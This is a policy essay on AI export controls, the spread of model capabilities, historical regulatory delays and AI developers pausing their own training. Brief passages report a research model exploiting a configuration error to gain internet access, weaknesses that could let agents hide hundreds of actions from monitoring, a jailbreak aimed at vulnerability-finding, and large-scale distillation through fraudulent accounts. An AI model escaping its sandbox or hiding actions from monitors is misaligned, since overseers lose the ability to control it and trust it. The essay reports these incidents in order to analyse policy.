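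A former congressman argues against export controls on chips in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them that way, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American products too. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

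Those figures don't show how many chips Huawei would have sold without the controls, since the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway. The satellite example is still a fair warning about controls that the United States imposes alone. It also supports the MATCH Act, which he opposes, because a substitute is harder to develop if every supplier of chipmaking machines refuses to help.

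### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released that week, or to the more capable Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

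According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

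The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* why this was new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

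An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. On 26 June a second letter let selected partners, including American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

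The controls lasted 18 days. They show that a government can cut off access to a model within hours while the model runs on its developer's servers, whereas a uranium supplier cannot do this with fuel it has already delivered. But the letter was indiscriminate, and for two weeks it kept the models from the people who defend power stations and banks as well as from possible attackers.

The November chip rule avoids the legal question about remote access because it controls the shipment of chips to a data centre and does not treat renting them as an export. It also abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. A standing control on weights, which are what a thief would take, would have been easier to defend in court than the letter.

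### How quickly models spread

Controls on one company's model are useful only until someone else offers a similar one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests.

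Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may have shrunk less than the difference between them. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. The lag in a specific dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, may differ from the lag in general ability. Still, even the longest of these estimates is under two years, whereas the later bomb projects in Hymans's study took 17 years.

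Developers can catch up through distillation, which is training one model on another's output. In 2023 a Stanford team paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model called Alpaca, which followed instructions in a similar way to OpenAI's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies mostly imitated the original's style and improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover.

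Later results were stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its own R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it evaded no controls, but the method would work on a competitor's model if the competitor sold enough access to it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the company has to look for patterns across accounts. Export controls on weights would not stop distillation. Checking customers' identities would make it harder but would place some burden on honest users.

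### The case against nonproliferation for AI

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and argue that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They don't think chips will meet that condition for long. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to replace American suppliers, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They argue that nonproliferation will be even harder if slightly older open models prove good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

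They add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They treat this difference as a reason not to copy nuclear controls, but it also partly supports restricting chips. Controls on plutonium fail completely if enough for one bomb gets through, whereas a country that wanted a million chips and got 10,000 would still have far less computing power. Their objection is stronger for misuse by small groups, since a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime.

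In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could make society less safe. Limiting powerful models to a few companies or governments concentrates power. If everyone depends on those few models, one flaw or theft could harm everyone at once. Restrictions also deny the models to people who would use them for defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, regardless of who has the models. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and banks have more of that context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defence there.

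Resilience works against models from any country, including those that export controls don't reach. But it takes time to build, and some attacks cost much less than defending against them. A hospital can restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, but an engineered pandemic would be far harder to recover from. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for models that could help someone cause a pandemic.

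### What a few months could buy

Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country a window of time before others catch up, and they ask what the country will do with that time. The best argument for controls that can only delay is that defenders could use a restricted model first, fix the flaws it finds, and be better prepared when attackers get something similar. The second June letter followed this approach by returning Mythos 5 to defenders of critical infrastructure before anyone else.

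The benefit of delaying attackers' access to a model depends on how fast software owners fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good model in three months. If the owners fix half of the remaining flaws every month, 125 will be left when the attackers start, compared with about 700 if fixing half takes six months.

Officials could check this by recording how many flaws the early users found, how many the owners had fixed, and how many customers had installed the fixes by the time an unrestricted model could find the same flaws. They could also compare break-ins at organisations with early access to those at similar organisations without it. If most of the flaws were still open when an unrestricted model could find them, the restriction would have inconvenienced honest users for little gain.

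The window is harder to use against biological weapons. A three-month lead would help companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening orders, but it would do very little for vaccines, which usually take years to develop and stockpile.

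## How late rules arrive, and what makes them faster

A few months' head start could also help lawmakers, but they rarely finish a rule that quickly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bombs. Four other cases have clear enough dates to show why some rules take decades and others take months.

| Hazard | First clear warning | First rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
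| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | July 1838, with a much stronger law in August 1852 | 22 years, then 14 more |
| Thalidomide | November 1961 | October 1962 | 11 months |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | June 1976 | 3 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer | June 1974 | Treaty signed September 1987, in force January 1989 | 13 to 15 years |

### From warning to rule

In 1816 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Washington* on the Ohio River and killed several people. After more explosions, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a law in July 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected but didn't define a safe boiler. District judges chose the inspectors, who each applied their own standard.

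On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire after racing another boat down the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. Congress was able to pass a much stronger law 33 days later because senators were already working on a bill. The law limited boiler pressure, required a water-pressure test, and made pilots and engineers get licences. But it left out ferries and tugs, and enforcement still varied from port to port. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over 1,000 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

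The thalidomide law came much faster. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By November 1961, when doctors identified it as a cause of severe birth defects, it had harmed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An American company had applied in 1960 to sell it. The law then let companies sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

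Newspapers told her story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law that October. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had introduced a bill, largely about drug prices, in 1961. The scandal got the bill passed, but Congress dropped most of the price controls. The law ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The FDA then spent more than 20 years checking drugs it had approved before 1962. The 11 months in the table would be 25 years if the count started in 1937, when an untested medicine killed about 100 Americans.

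Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species, got its rules without a disaster. In June 1973 scientists at a conference worried that the new hybrid molecules might be dangerous, for example if someone put genes from a cancer virus into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

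The guidelines bound only publicly funded researchers, so companies could legally ignore them. The Asilomar meeting had also excluded biological weapons and the ethics of genetically altering people from its agenda. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the experiments, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years. The record doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the danger was always small.

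In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not sign the international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, until September 1987. British scientists had alarmed the public in 1985 by reporting a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but researchers did not confirm that CFCs were causing it until after the treaty was signed.

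The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and it left out several other chemicals that destroy ozone. But it let members vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty. By 1990 they had agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

Stuart Russell's view that only a disaster will move leaders on AI fits the steamboat and thalidomide cases better than the NIH and CFC cases, where somebody could act without persuading a whole industry. NIH could withhold money from a laboratory, and a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. AI developers, however, have their own money, and nobody sells a substitute for a frontier model. The steamboat and thalidomide disasters also helped only because somebody had a bill ready, and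 Congress passed its contents whether or not they addressed what had gone wrong.

### The cases that don't make the list

All four hazards eventually got a rule, so they are little evidence of how often warnings go unheeded. With leaded petrol, a warning went unheeded for decades. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery. Public-health experts warned that exhaust fumes could poison the general public more slowly, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee spent about seven months on the question, mainly examining drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926. The United States began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the sales pause.

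There is also an opposite bias, because people forget the dangerous technologies that nobody built. States have started or seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on the count, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The United States also dropped plans for a nuclear-powered aircraft. These decisions left few traces, so historians probably undercount them.

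It's often hard to tell why a government stopped a project. The nuclear aircraft was expensive as well as dangerous, and missiles could do its job. Dropping a project because it is useless is a poor precedent for giving up something valuable. Medical research offers better examples. During the Covid pandemic, deliberately infecting volunteers might have shown sooner whether vaccines worked, and saved many lives, but ethical objections kept such trials out of vaccine approval.

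Scientists' disapproval can also restrain research without any law. For years climate researchers avoided studying how to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2006 the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for such research, and papers on the subject multiplied. A norm like this can take effect much sooner than a law, but one respected dissenter may be enough to end it.

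Governments have sometimes given up powerful technologies, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made this easier. The technologies they abandoned tended to need years of spending before they produced anything useful, and often had a single owner who could cancel them. AI companies earn money from each model they release, and several of them would have to stop development.

### What AI's pace does to a two-year review

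METR measures progress in AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become during three waiting periods.

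| Waiting period | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as in the June executive order | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 18 months, the NRC's limit for a new reactor | 23 times | 6 times |
| Two years, the deadline for an environmental impact statement | 64 times | 11 times |

The lead also changes often. If a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, the lead would change about 15 times in two years. Seven weeks is a median, so a few long stays at the top would reduce that number.

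A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous, and METR's tasks come mostly from software work. No one knows whether the trend will hold for another two years.

A regulator doesn't have to write new rules for every model. The NIH guidelines of 1976 sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. Scientists constantly invented new experiments, but a committee usually only had to decide which level each one belonged in. An AI regulator could similarly spend 18 months deciding what safeguards each level of capability requires, then take a few days to work out which level a new model had reached.

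This works only if the rules for each level are ready before a model reaches it. Suppose each level covered a tenfold increase in task length. If task length doubled every four months, models would pass through a level in about 13 months. A regulator that wrote rules for one level at a time, and took 18 months over each, would fall further behind with every level. To keep up, it would have to work on two levels at once, which means writing rules for models that don't exist yet.

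### Emergency stops, deadlines and provisional approval

With an emergency power, officials can stop something dangerous before they have finished studying it. The FAA used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when most other countries had done so. It could have acted after the first crash, when its own analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. Instead, it told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

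The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government a similar power over AI. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write the rules, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports. But an official would still have to decide to issue the order, and may hesitate because stopping a popular model will bring immediate complaints, while waiting may turn out to do no harm.

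Deadlines put pressure on regulators to decide faster. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has accepted target dates for its decisions. Typical review times fell from around two years to around one. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The rush may have caused some of those problems, although the FDA may also have left its hardest cases until close to the deadline.

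It also matters what happens if an agency misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with one possible 30-day extension. They would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release a model if the government didn't finish its review in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The drug law worked much the same way until 1962, and Americans were lucky to have a reviewer as stubborn as Kelsey. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal protects the public better but gives a slow agency no reason to hurry.

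Provisional approval shortens the wait by letting companies supply some of the proof after sales begin. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit if the company agreed to confirm the benefit later. HIV patients got effective drugs years sooner. But in 2011 the FDA also used this process to approve Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, before anyone had shown that it helped babies. A larger trial found in 2019 that Makena didn't work, and the company resisted withdrawing it until the FDA forced it off the market in 2023.

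A regulator could give provisional approval to an AI model more safely than to a drug, because the developer can switch off access to the model within hours. The approval would need an expiry date, so that it lapses if the developer never provides the required proof. Provisional approval makes no sense once a model's weights are published, because the developer can no longer switch off access.

### Outside standards and the EU's delay

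Legislators can save time by settling the aims of a law and leaving the technical details to specialists. This worked well under the Montreal Protocol because expert panels regularly reviewed the science and members could then vote on new limits. The approach failed in the 1838 steamboat law, when Congress left the details to inspectors without requiring them to agree on any standards.

The EU's AI Act ran into a different problem because the standards meant to support it were late. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. Before then, European standards bodies were supposed to write detailed standards, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and companies objected that they would have to obey rules without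 knowing how.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were drafted after its duties for high-risk systems but took effect before them. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the law was already half written. They have applied since August 2025 because the Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice to supply the detail until formal standards exist. A temporary code like this is probably the simplest protection against late standards, but companies can decline to sign it.

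### Expiry dates

An expiry date can make a rule easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it. It also forces legislators to review the rule. But if they are too divided to renew it, even a good rule will expire. In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary authority over security at high-risk chemical plants and then extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted overwhelmingly for another extension, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The authority lapsed, and inspectors lost the power to check about 3,200 sites.

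The best-known AI proposal with an expiry date would have restricted regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objecting to a three-year limit at a debate on 1 December: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At one doubling every four months, three years would be nine doublings. An AI law would have to expire much sooner to limit the damage from a mistake, and Congress would then have to keep returning to the subject.

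### When developers pause themselves

Practitioners can stop work sooner than any legislature can force them to, as the DNA researchers did in 1974. OpenAI has done so twice this year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), moved resources towards safety.

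The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

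On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

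OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone and decided for themselves when to start again. Their pauses resemble the leaded-petrol pause more than the one in 1974, when DNA researchers asked every laboratory to stop and new rules later replaced the pause.

Outsiders also can't easily check that a pause is real. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. He still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Regulators could likewise require companies to report their training schedules, with penalties for lying.

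A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster rivals, Business Standard reports. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes a company that uses its lead to work on safety from one that drops out of the race. A company using its lead can slow down only until rivals catch up, while dropping out leaves the danger for those still developing AI to manage.

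But Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that everyone must race. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world your country leads is worth 1, and a world your rival leads is worth v. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the outcome is worth halfway between the last two, or (1 + v)/2. When your rival holds back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5, and holding back has an expected value of 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Rushing is then better only if v is below about 0.11, which means your country considers a world led by its rival almost as bad as extinction.

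But if your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. Each side wants to do what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise not to rush could change the outcome. The calculation assumes that both sides accept figures like these, and a government that thinks the danger is a hoax will rush whatever its rival does.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for legislation by Congress alongside Anthropic's own measures. One principle would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety research.

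At the recent pace, task length would grow by about 40% to 70% in 60 to 90 days, far less than during a two-year review. The rule would also not restrict other uses of the model, so it would burden developers less than a delay to release. Separating safety research from work that makes models more capable is difficult, since better training methods often do both. Under Anthropic's version, the company itself decides which work counts as safety research.

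### The next Congress

The United States probably won't make any of these measures compulsory before the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Voters have given the new Congress a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, Lau and colleagues report. Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Hindustan Times, *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*, 2026), so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each house,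 so if everyone voted, the party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Four votes look attainable, since several of the AI bills already have Republican sponsors. Eleven would be much harder to get, so a bill's chances depend mainly on whether Trump would sign it. He told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, but also threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda. Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI, because it would take work away from their own committees.

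State legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws could also give Congress tested rules to copy.

If an AI disaster happened in 2027, Congress could act as fast as it did in 1852 and 1962, because it already has many draft bills. It would probably pass whichever one was closest to ready, so the details of these bills matter now. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, still might not cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face.
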